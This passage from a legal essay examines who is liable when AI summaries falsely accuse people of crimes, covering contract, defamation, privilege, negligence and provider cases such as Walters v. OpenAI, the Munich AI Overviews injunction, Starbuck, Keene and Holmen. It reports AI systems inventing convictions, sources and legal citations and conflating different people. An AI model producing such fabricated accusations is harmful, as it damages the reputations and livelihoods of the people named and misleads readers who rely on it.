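1. Save the summary and open its sources. Take the supplier's registration number from a contract or invoice and compare it with the number in any official record, since the trading name on a van may belong to several companies.
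2. Check when the events happened and who owned the firm then. New owners may have bought a company with a bad past, as the mosque's trustees took over a building with one.
3. Set aside anything that may have come from the same AI answer. A forum post from last month or a remark by a competitor adds little unless it leads to a separate record.
4. Send the supplier the exact text and ask for something the buyer can verify. Wolf River could have pointed to the attorney general's list of defendants. A supplier whose name is on a sanctions list by coincidence could send its registration certificate and a list of its owners.
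5. If the claim came from a screening vendor, ask for the original article and the details that matched. A vendor that can supply only a score hasn't given the buyer enough to justify ending a contract.
6. Read the termination clause before cancelling or withholding payment. A lawyer should see any sanctions match that survives the checks, because the buyer may have to freeze money or report the match instead of simply walking away.

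Someone with authority to keep the supplier should then make the decision and record the evidence for it. If the claim is false, the buyer should correct the supplier's risk score and ask the vendor to fix its database. The buyer should also tell the supplier which search produced the text, because other customers may have read it and left without saying why.

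## When the institution that acted is liable

MacIsaac sued Google but not the First Nation that cancelled his concert. Someone in his position can also consider suing the institution that acted on the claim, usually for breach of contract, defamation or negligence.

Suppose a theatre agrees to pay a singer, Anna Reid, $10,000 for a concert. A week beforehand, the manager reads in an AI summary that she has a fraud conviction and cancels without calling her. The conviction belongs to another Anna Reid.

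### Breach of contract

Reid has to prove that she and the theatre had a binding agreement, that the theatre broke it, and how much she lost. The manager's honest belief is no defence unless the contract allowed the theatre to cancel over an allegation alone. Reid can claim her fee, minus whatever the cancellation saved her or let her earn. If she saves $1,000 on travel and earns $2,500 from another job that night, the theatre owes her $6,500 of her $10,000 fee.

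How carefully the manager checked makes little difference to this claim. Canadian dismissal cases follow the same logic. Bennett Jones' *Workplace Investigations Perfection is not the Standard* explains that serious misconduct can justify a dismissal even if the employer never investigated it properly. Mondaq's *Termination of employment based on theft and an employer's duty to investigate* describes a Manitoba ruling that an employer owes an employee no procedural fairness unless the contract expressly requires it. An employer that investigates thoroughly but dismisses the wrong person has no such justification. A theatre that acts against the wrong singer is therefore liable in contract however carefully it checked, but it may not be liable if it was right about the singer, even if it checked carelessly.

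Carelessness can still increase the damages. *Workplace Investigation Gone Wrong* (Wong, 2023) reports that an Ontario court awarded an employee bad-faith damages because of an improper investigation. A singer hired for one night would probably find it harder to get such damages.

The main obstacle to a contract claim is that many subjects have no contract, or have one with a broad morals clause. Contract damages also tend to cover the cancelled concert but not the bookings Reid loses later because of the rumour. She needs a different claim to recover those losses.

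### Repeating the accusation

Cancelling a concert isn't defamatory in itself, but the manager will probably have to explain it to somebody. If the manager tells the staff by email that Reid has a fraud conviction, or posts that on the theatre's website, the theatre has published the accusation.

Naming the AI system as the source is no defence in itself. Under the *republication rule* in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it" (quoted in Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*). English law has a similar *repetition rule*. A 2023 article in New Law Journal applies it to employees who copy a chatbot's false statement into an email to someone outside the firm, and says their employer could be liable too.

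Expressing doubt doesn't help much either. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in Reason's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* that, under the Restatement, people who repeat a defamatory statement can be liable even if they expressly say they don't believe it. In another Reason post, he describes a Rhode Island case in which a newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer had committed arson. The court held that the report could be defamatory even though the newspaper had said that some residents were stretching the facts. The theatre would therefore be in much the same position whether it said "Google's AI says Reid has a fraud conviction, but it can make mistakes" or "Reid has a fraud conviction".

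The label may help against a claimant other than Reid. If the manager forwards the summary to a festival, which drops Reid and loses ticket sales, the festival might sue for *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that someone relied on. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on information as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. But that reasoning concerns the festival's losses, whereas Reid's claim is for defamation, to which the repetition rule applies.

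A venue is better off reviewing AI output before it goes out, even though the same statement could seem to penalise checking. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, in the taskforce's view, a person publishes AI output if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication, and that manually reviewing the output first makes them more likely to count as its publisher. But a manager who writes an email is its publisher anyway, and a business that deliberately uses AI to issue public statements is also more likely to count as one. Review affects who counts as the publisher mainly when a system sends text automatically, and it gives the venue a chance to stop a false statement.

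To succeed in England, Reid must still show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) describes this threshold as high. US law usually requires fault. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Carey v. Mt. Desert Island Hosp* (1995) lists at least negligence by the publisher among the elements of defamation, so a theatre that had made a reasonable check might escape liability in the US.

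Reason's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* observes that a false statement to even one person can do substantial damage if that person is deciding whether to hire the subject. In most US states, the first speaker can also be liable for foreseeable repetition. One factor is whether the speaker indicated that the information should not be passed on, so a manager who has to warn somebody should at least mark the message confidential.

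If the manager gives the reason only to Reid, there is normally no publication. But the next venue may ask her why the concert fell through, and an honest answer would repeat the accusation. In the Maine case, Carey argued that an employer should be liable when it forces someone to repeat a defamatory statement in this way. US courts disagree about this theory, called *compelled self-publication*.

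### When a warning is privileged

A theatre has to be able to warn its own security staff about a possible danger without first proving it in court. *Qualified privilege* protects some false statements made honestly to people with a proper interest in hearing them. Mondaq's *Historic defamation decision recognizes new defence* explains that in Canada, the speaker must have a duty or interest that justifies the statement, and the listener must have a corresponding interest in receiving it. The Restatement has a similar privilege for certain warnings. In Volokh's example, Alan isn't liable for telling Betty about a rumour that her employee Charlie is a thief.

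The privilege can protect an institution even when its mistake shuts someone out of a whole market. In England, the General Council of the Bar wrote to the heads and senior clerks of all barristers' chambers, wrongly stating that certain people weren't solicitors and that barristers therefore couldn't properly accept work from them. Those people sued and lost. 5RB's *Kearns v General Council of the Bar*, a case note from a barristers' chambers, explains that the Court of Appeal relied on the council's existing relationship with the recipients, which required frank communication. The claimants hadn't alleged *malice*, which here usually means that the speaker didn't honestly believe the statement or had an improper motive. The judgment quoted in *Kearns and Others v The General Council of the Bar* adds that the law should grant privilege more readily within an established relationship than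 between strangers.

Checking matters more outside such a relationship. In 2012 the same court considered an email to about 900 people that falsely accused a director of a register of interpreters of abusing her position. The sender was trying to have her voted out. According to 5RB, the court found no privilege for the emails to interpreters who couldn't vote. It also held that the trial judge could consider the sender's failure to verify the accusation or ask the director for her side. The emails to voters would have been privileged, but the sender lost that protection because he didn't honestly believe what he wrote. The director kept her £30,000 in damages.

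Applied to Reid's concert, the English cases suggest roughly these results:

| Whom the manager tells | Is the theatre protected? |
|---|---|
| Reid alone | Yes, because there is normally no publication |
| The head of security and the box office manager | Probably, if the manager honestly believes the claim and they need to know it |
| A theatre with which the manager has no connection | Uncertain, but an attempt to verify the claim would help |
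| Ticket-holders or the public | Probably not by this privilege |

Public bodies may have to be more careful about what they share, even with their own staff. In *Clift v Slough Borough Council* (2010), a council circulated a woman's entry on its violent persons register to employees who didn't need it, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on privilege.

An English theatre that made a public announcement could try the statutory defence for publication in the public interest. It must have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, and a New Law Journal article quotes the courts' test that it must have made "such enquiries and checks as it is reasonable to expect" of it. The article concludes that someone who unknowingly repeats a false AI statement can't use this defence. That seems too strong, because a theatre could check thoroughly and still be wrong.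 But a manager who had read only the AI summary would almost certainly fail the test, and a singer's old conviction may not be a matter of public interest.

### Negligence towards someone who loses only money

For a negligence claim, Reid must first show that the theatre owed her a duty of care. This is hard because her loss is *purely economic*, meaning it doesn't result from an injury to her or damage to her property. Courts are wary of such claims because one careless act can cost many people money. Two Canadian cases about mistaken accusations show when courts might make an exception.

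João Correia was 62 when his employer, Canac Kitchens, dismissed him for theft in 2002 and police arrested him. Private investigators working undercover at the plant had identified a different man. According to Law Times, their reports called the suspect Joao Corriero and put him in his mid-twenties, but the head of human resources confused the two men. Nobody had shown the undercover agent the photograph of Correia that Canac had on file. The prosecutor dropped the charge four months later.

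In 2008 the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected Correia's negligence claim against Canac, which had employed Correia, but allowed the one against the investigators to proceed. *The Unusual Suspect* (Harrison and Barrass, 2008) explains that the court protected the employer because a duty of care might discourage honest people from reporting crime, and because it would conflict with a Supreme Court ruling that an employee can't sue separately in tort over bad faith in a dismissal. Correia could still sue in contract for wrongful dismissal. The court also let a claim for intentional infliction of mental distress proceed against all the defendants. *Negligent Investigation, Infliction of Distress, and Economic Torts* (Neyers, 2008) quotes the court's requirement that the conduct be "flagrant and outrageous". An arrest based on a careless mistake might meet that requirement, but a discreet email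 to Reid probably wouldn't.

Wanda Young had more success. In 1994 she submitted a paper for a social work class at Memorial University in Newfoundland and attached a first-person account by an abuse victim who had become an abuser. She had copied the account from a textbook but left out the footnote. Her professor took it for a confession and, without asking her, told the director of the school, who reported her to child protection services. Officials put her on a child abuse registry, and she did not find out for more than two years. According to York University's *Young v Bella* (2007), she cleared up the misunderstanding within days of being contacted, but by then she had given up on the social work programme and employers had heard about the suspicions.

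A jury awarded Young $839,400, according to Memorial University's *Supreme Court supports appeal against Memorial professors* (2006). The university argued that liability would discourage people from reporting abuse, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict because the relationship between a university and its student created duties on both sides. The Court expressly left open whether strangers owe each other such a duty. Osborne notes in *Defamation and Negligence* that lawyers had commonly thought defamation was the only claim available for harm to reputation.

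Later Canadian courts have not extended Young's victory to employees. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *No Claim in Negligence for Improper Workplace Investigation*, the court in *Luan v ADP Canada* found the employment relationship close enough for a duty of care but refused to impose one because it would change employment law too much. Coaching Association of Canada's *Workplace investigations* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the court accepted that a careless investigation could foreseeably cost an employee money but wanted employers to keep investigating wrongdoing.

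English law makes an important exception for references. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer that writes a reference for a former employee owes that person a duty of reasonable care, even though the loss is purely economic. A theatre might owe Reid the same duty if it gives her a reference at another venue's request, but merely deciding not to book her isn't giving a reference.

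The taskforce's statement doesn't fill this gap. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded that established concepts such as negligence already provide remedies for AI harms. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, and his colleagues were describing existing law, under which a claimant still has to establish a duty of care. The statement isn't binding, although Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says that English judges have adopted earlier ones on other subjects. The statement's strongest remarks about checking concern professionals, who could be negligent if they fail to validate AI outputs. Professionals usually owe their clients a duty already, but a theatre has no such relationship with a singer it has never met.

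If Reid has a contract, she should therefore sue on that first. If she has only applied for a slot, a negligence claim against the theatre will probably fail. Her chances would be better against a music school where she was a student or an association that had accepted her as a member, because she could compare her position with Young's.

### Refusals that leave no claim

Now suppose Reid has only sent the theatre a recording. The manager reads the AI summary, deletes her email and books somebody else without telling anyone why. The theatre has broken no contract, published no accusation and probably owes her no duty of care. Reid has lost the work because of a false statement, but she has no ordinary claim against the theatre. Volokh writes of people who believe a false story that "it's not a tort for them to avoid you".

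Statutes fill part of this gap, for example by requiring notice to job applicants and banning discrimination. Where no statute applies, the subject's main legal claim is against whoever made or spread the statement.

A good reason not to fill the gap completely is that a householder shouldn't have to justify every plumber she doesn't hire. That reason is much weaker for an institution that screens thousands of people by the same method, because its mistakes can follow a pattern that no single person being screened can see. A narrow duty to tell people about a damaging AI claim before refusing them would let them correct it without giving anyone a right to be hired or booked.

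An institution can also take on this duty by writing a right of reply into its contracts, but someone who hasn't yet signed a contract may not be able to enforce that right.

### How much checking is reasonable

Where a duty of care exists, the *standard of care* is the amount of care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A case about a barge provides one way to estimate it.

In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving boats in New York harbour when a barge loaded with flour came loose, drifted away and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* quotes the answer, now known as the *Hand formula*. If P is the probability of an accident, L the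 size of the loss and B the burden of preventing it, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Hand decided that the attendant should have been on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of its own loss.

Suppose a $50 search of court records would catch 95% of false accusations against singers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the summary about Reid is false, and that wrongly cancelling would cost her $10,000. Without the search, her expected loss is $5,000 (0.5 × $10,000). The search would prevent 95% of that, or $4,750, for $50. By the Hand formula, a theatre that owes her a duty of care is clearly careless if it doesn't pay for the search.

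The search would cover its $50 cost even if only one accusation in 190 were false, rather than one in two, because $10,000 × 0.95 / 190 is $50. The institution can also use the formula to decide when to stop checking. With an even chance that the accusation is false, the expected loss from errors the first search missed is $250. A second search that caught all of them would be worth its $50 cost, but a private investigator at $2,000 would not.

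Courts rarely do this arithmetic, since nobody knows the exact probability and some losses, such as a damaged reputation, are hard to price. The burden also includes delay, so a $50 search that takes six weeks is a much greater burden than its fee suggests if the concert is on Saturday.

The theatre has little reason to pay $50 for the search, because nearly all of the $4,750 in losses that the search would prevent are Reid's. It may even find a cheaper singer. Liability gives the theatre a reason to search if subjects can enforce it. The search would be the cheaper option if the theatre expected to pay for just over 1% of those losses ($4,750 × 0.0105 is about $50). But that share is zero when no claim is available, and it may be close to zero even with a good claim, because few people will hire a lawyer to recover $10,000.

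### How lawyers acquired a duty to verify

Lawyers are legally required to make a reasonable inquiry before signing court papers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge used this existing rule to fine two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

The problem grew quickly. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that had counted 1,345 incidents of invented citations by April 2026. The incidents involved 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Judges across the US have issued more than 100 orders about AI in court filings, some banning it and others requiring lawyers to disclose its use.

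In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to understand an AI tool's limits and to check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. In March 2026 New York's courts adopted a policy, in force since 1 June, that includes a model rule judges can choose to adopt. Under the rule, anyone who files a document must carefully review any AI-assisted text and independently make sure that it contains no invented cases. By signing the document, they certify that they did so, and a court can punish them if they didn't.

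In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) finds three duties in the New York documents: know the tool's limits, verify in proportion to the task, and review the result before filing it. These duties would also suit a theatre. Before cancelling over an alleged conviction, the theatre should get the court record and compare it with Reid's details, but a possible error in an album title needs hardly any checking.

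Williams is sceptical about how well these duties work. Lawyers can't verify in proportion to the risk unless they know how often a tool fails at a given task and how often reviewers notice, and there is little evidence about either. One of the lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* filed invented material even though the firm's own written rules called for an independent check. Williams also points out that reviewers can't look up a citation that is missing. Similarly, rereading Reid's summary won't reveal an identifying detail that it leaves out.

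The comparison with lawyers has limits. A lawyer's mistake goes before a judge who can impose a fine and an opponent with a strong reason to find it, while a theatre's mistake may never reach anyone who can correct it. The lawyers' rules also built on an existing duty, so although they are good evidence of what a careful institution should do, they are weak support for saying that it owes a duty to a stranger. If venue associations or insurers adopted similar rules, a court could use them to judge a theatre's conduct once a performer had established a duty.

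### The pressure from safety claims

People hurt by an employee can also sue the employer for *negligent hiring*, arguing that the employer knew, or would have discovered with reasonable care, that the employee was dangerous. Courts have long recognised duties to prevent physical injury, but an applicant who wrongly loses a job often has no negligence claim. An employer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore tend to reject anyone with an alarming search result.

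The Hand formula can support that caution in some cases. Suppose the $50 search wrongly clears 1% of guilty people, and each such mistake leads to a $1 million injury. If the accused person is as likely to be guilty as innocent, this adds an expected loss of $5,000 (0.5 × 0.01 × $1 million), slightly more than the $4,750 that the search saves innocent people. A nursery therefore shouldn't rely on that search alone to clear a carer. Wrongly clearing a singer accused of fraud would do far less harm, so the theatre has little excuse for skipping the search.

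The nursery can postpone the carer's start while it gets better evidence, and it can pass a genuine concern to the authorities. Both are better than hiring the carer based on a weak search or rejecting everyone the AI accuses. In Young's case, the Supreme Court said that people with information that a child may be in danger must report it immediately and don't have to investigate first, although they need reasonable cause. The York University commentary argues that even requiring reasonable cause could deter people from reporting weaker suspicions, and that it would be better for them to report everything and let the authorities investigate. That is a reasonable argument about reporting, but it gives an employer much less reason to reject somebody over an unchecked suspicion.

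A good check also helps against both kinds of lawsuit. If the nursery hires the carer and she turns out to be dangerous, it can show that it compared the court record with her date of birth and had good reason to think the conviction was another woman's. If it rejects her and she sues, its notes from the check can show why it believed the conviction was hers. A nursery that rejects everyone with a bad search result may avoid some negligent hiring claims, but it will have no such notes to defend a rejection.

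## When the AI provider is liable

Anna Reid, the singer who lost a concert over another woman's fraud conviction, could also sue the company whose AI system wrote the false summary. The company would probably answer that it had warned readers about mistakes and linked to its sources, so the theatre should have checked. A Georgia judge accepted a version of this argument in May 2025, but a Munich court rejected one a year later.

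### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm that defended OpenAI, he asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint on the web. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that named Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and it added details when Riehl asked for more.

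Riehl had many reasons to doubt the summary. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists these from the court's order: ChatGPT's own warnings, terms of use stating that its output might be inaccurate, his earlier experience of "flat-out fictional responses", and a copy of the actual complaint. He testified that he established within about ninety minutes that the summary wasn't true. He also admitted that he hadn't believed it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

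Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company *summary judgment*, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. She gave three independent grounds:

1. No reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have understood the summary as stating "actual facts" about Walters.
2. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence that anyone there could have known this answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described the company's work to reduce such errors, and Walters didn't rebut that testimony. The judge rejected his argument that releasing software capable of inventing facts was careless in itself.
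3. Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages, and the judge found that he couldn't recover presumed or punitive damages either.

OpenAI would have won on the third ground even if it had never warned anybody, so the case supports disclaimers less than it first appears to. The warnings Riehl received were also unusually specific. A reply that ChatGPT can't open a document gives the reader a reason to distrust its summary of that document, which a general notice about AI mistakes doesn't do. The manager who cancelled Reid's concert had no such specific warning and no court file to check.

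Inforrm argues that as people trust AI systems more, courts will find it harder to assume that readers don't take the systems' answers as fact. A provider that makes its system more accurate also makes it more reasonable for readers to believe the remaining errors.

### The Munich publishers

Two companies in a Munich media group, one of which publishes books and magazines about technology and history, were accused of fraud in Google's AI Overviews. PPC Land reports that on 20 January 2026, a search for the parent company's name and *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme") produced an overview describing the publisher as known for disreputable business practices. Its sections covered the features of the alleged scheme and what victims could do. The accusations included billing people for "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls that never took place.

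This was another case of conflation. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that the warning notice the overview drew on concerned a different company, which really was under suspicion.

A search on 26 January produced a similar answer. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address the same day, saying it couldn't process the letter and directing them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the accusations were still there, in substantially the same form. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

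On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims. Google had argued that it was only gathering other people's information, and that EU law protected it as a host or search engine unless it was notified of an obvious violation and failed to act. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's software had organised the material in a new way and linked the publishers to other named companies, which none of the cited pages did. Google also controlled the system and could have compared its text with those pages.

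The court was concerned that the publishers might have no remedy if Google weren't responsible, because a website that never accused them had done nothing wrong. German courts have given search engines special protection because people need them to find anything online, but the judges thought people could use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews.

Google also said that users know AI can be unreliable and can check the links. The court responded by citing the "front-page reader" of German media law, who reads a headline but not the article inside. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and the overview read like a complete answer with no hint of doubt. The judges added that Google was making its own feature sound largely untrustworthy, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

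Under the order, published as LG München I (2026), Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers. The order awards the publishers no damages, so it is more limited than some headlines suggested. German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were careless, whereas Walters had to prove fault because he sought damages. The two cases therefore conflict less over the outcome than over what courts should expect of a reader.

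Google said in June that it would appeal, describing the mistakes as "specific and narrow errors" rather than a flaw in how AI Overviews work. No decision on an appeal is known.

The Regional Court of Berlin II issued the second German ruling only days after the Munich one (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). A perfume company had complained under trade mark and competition law about a search engine's AI answers on imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another German decision and says the courts took different approaches but started from the same principle, that a provider loses most of a search engine's protection if its AI output counts as its own statement. Because the Berlin case concerned perfume brands, it is at best indirect support for someone accused of fraud.

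In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI overview. It denied an injunction to the plastic surgeons who had sued, because it found that the text about a medical procedure wasn't false when read in full.

### Starbuck and Keene

Two American judges have since let defamation suits against Google continue. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 answers from Google's AI tools. The answers accused him of sexual assault, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. He alleges that both the accusations and the sources cited for them were invented. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that at this stage a Delaware court considers only whether the suit could possibly succeed.

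Google relied on its warnings, as OpenAI had done. Judge Adams declined to consider them yet, because nothing before her showed which warnings the people who read about Starbuck had seen. She did rule that, under Delaware law, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the recipient believed the statement, only that the recipient would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have helped OpenAI less in Delaware.

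Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak because it came from Google's own chatbot. The chatbot produced both the claim that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and an alleged admission that Google had deliberately biased the system against him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that he said constantly made false statements. The judge accepted both allegations for now because they could be true. Starbuck will probably need Google's internal records to prove either, since the chatbot could have invented both.

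James Keene's case in Illinois deals more directly with links. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and earned a pardon by working in prison as an FBI informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) sets out the four overviews he complained about and how Judge Thomas Durkin ruled on 14 September:

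| Search | What the overview stated, according to Keene | May the claim continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Keene net worth | He is serving life without parole for multiple convictions | Yes |
| Jimmy Keene net worth | He is serving life without parole for murdering three women | Yes |
| Jimmy Keene net worth | He has a conviction for drug trafficking | No |
| Is Jimmy Keene still alive | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |

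Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of these statements. The life sentence probably came from information about Hall.

Google argued that the overviews were a starting point and that anyone could have opened Wikipedia. Durkin thought the links discouraged checking, because a citation suggests that the overview summarises verifiable facts and that no further research is necessary. He distinguished Walters's case because Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work, after plenty of signs that it might be wrong, whereas someone who types a name into Google wants facts. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, since Keene's lawyer had found none in test searches, so the judge left that question for later.

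Neither ruling means that Google defamed anyone. The judges haven't decided what Google knew, who read the answers, or whether a prominent warning would have protected it. The Delaware judge didn't have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that for the sake of argument. In January 2024, Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* also allowed Walters's suit in Georgia to proceed, but he lost 16 months later.

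Microsoft's Bing combined the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining them with the word "However". The educator sued in 2023, in a case very similar to MacIsaac's. In October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, which is private, so it may never produce a public ruling that could guide others.

### Fault and notice

If Reid sued in the United States, her chances would depend heavily on whether she was a public figure. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Spite is not part of the legal test. The proof must also be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Private people generally have to prove only negligence. Lopez, the bookkeeper, would be a private figure, and so might a singer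 with a small local following.

The actual malice test is hard to apply to software. Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible that a language model "knew" whether its next word was true, and asks how a company could know about a sentence nobody there had seen. Under existing law, a plaintiff suing an organisation must prove the state of mind of the people in it who were responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that includes the editor who approved the story, but nobody at Google approves an AI Overview about a particular person. Judge Adams noted that there is little law on this problem and put off deciding it until the two sides have exchanged evidence.

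Negligence suits the technology better, because a court can ask what precautions the provider took. In Walters's case, OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors were enough, but another plaintiff could point to a specific precaution the provider had skipped. For example, a provider could reasonably have a second AI model compare an accusation of murder with the cited pages before displaying it. A study of AI Overviews in spring 2026 checked every claim this way. The check would probably have caught the errors about Keene, but it wouldn't catch every case where the AI confuses two people, because a page about the other Anna Reid does support the sentence "Anna Reid has a fraud conviction."

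A private plaintiff who proves only negligence may still recover little. On matters of public concern, US courts presume damage to reputation only if the plaintiff proves actual malice. Other plaintiffs have to document a loss, as Wolf River Electric has tried to do with its cancelled contracts.

Telling the provider about the error can make fault easier to prove. Courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint made after a newspaper is printed doesn't show what the editor knew when it went to press. But an AI system writes a new answer for each search, and an answer that repeats the accusation after the complaint is arguably a new publication by a company that now knows the accusation is false. All 22 answers in Starbuck's suit came after his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. Reason also identifies continued publication after notice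 as a way to show actual malice.

Keene makes the same argument. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026, 16 months after his first complaint. He says Google had privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so this evidence may be crucial to his case.

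But a complaint about a false claim of a murder conviction doesn't give Google notice that its system will later call the same man a "former drug-dealing kingpin". A letter may also never reach anyone able to change the system. Reid should send the exact text, the search that produced it, and the court record showing the other woman's date of birth, and keep proof that the company received them. It would then be hard for the provider to claim that it didn't understand the mistake.

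### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for content "provided by another information content provider". Because of this, anyone suing over a defamatory post on a social network usually has to sue the person who wrote it. No one has settled whether Section 230 also protects companies whose AI systems write the text.

The argument against protection is that nobody else provided the false sentence. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes this view in a July discussion for the Hoover Institution (2026). The argument is persuasive in Keene's case because the page Google cited didn't contain the statements about his life sentence. Google would have a better argument for protection if an overview only quoted a false accusation from somebody's blog. Summaries that closely paraphrase such a page are harder to classify, and they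 may be the most common kind.

An advertising case, *Bouck*, gives plaintiffs some help. The judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Katten stresses that the decision doesn't bind other courts and that the appeals court may never affirm it. The Delaware ruling doesn't help plaintiffs, because Google based its motion on publication, fault and damages, not Section 230.

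### The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In Europe, people can also complain that an AI provider has processed inaccurate data about them. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT got right his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025.

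Holmen had seen the answer himself, so for a defamation claim he would also have needed to find another reader. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require one. It requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. noyb argued that a small notice that output may be wrong doesn't satisfy this duty. That is a strong argument, because the regulation has no exception for inaccurate data with a warning attached, but OpenAI can still argue about which steps are reasonable.

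noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added web search, which improved accuracy. ChatGPT had indeed stopped repeating the story, but noyb said the false information might still be inside the model.

Regulators don't fully agree on whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, although their answers can include it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said later that year that this depends on the model. If the Hamburg view is right, OpenAI may only have to stop the false answer from appearing. If a model contains the data, correcting the data could mean retraining the model, which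 is far more expensive.

A successful complaint leads to a correction or a fine rather than a payment to the person concerned. Reid could separately ask a European court for compensation, including for distress, but she would have to prove that the provider broke the rules and that this harmed her. Wolf River couldn't bring such a claim because it is a company.

### When the reader sues the provider

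If the theatre that cancelled Reid's concert had to refund tickets, it also lost money and might sue the provider for negligent misrepresentation. In US law, this claim covers information that a business supplies to guide other people's business decisions. Reid usually can't bring it herself, because she never believed the summary.

Disclaimers are much more effective here. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency gave credit to a client after the client's bank carelessly described the client as financially sound. The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty of care for such advice, but the agency lost because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". Courts might treat a clear warning on an AI summary similarly, at least when the reader is a business.

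A warning can shift the risk of an error from the provider to the theatre because the theatre chose to rely on the summary. Reid never saw the warning or agreed to anything, so she could reasonably say that the provider had no right to put her reputation at risk, whatever it told the theatre. The warning matters to her claim only if it changed what readers understood or showed that the provider had been careful.

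A customer can win a claim over a chatbot's wrong answer even if the chatbot linked to the right one. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to a family funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. It linked to a page stating that he couldn't. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. But Air Canada was advising its own customer about its own fares, so a theatre that used a free search page would have a weaker claim.

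### Product liability

A product liability claim concerns the system's design rather than a particular sentence the AI wrote. MacIsaac made this kind of argument when he pleaded that AI Overviews were defectively designed. Such claims are attractive because, in some forms, the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

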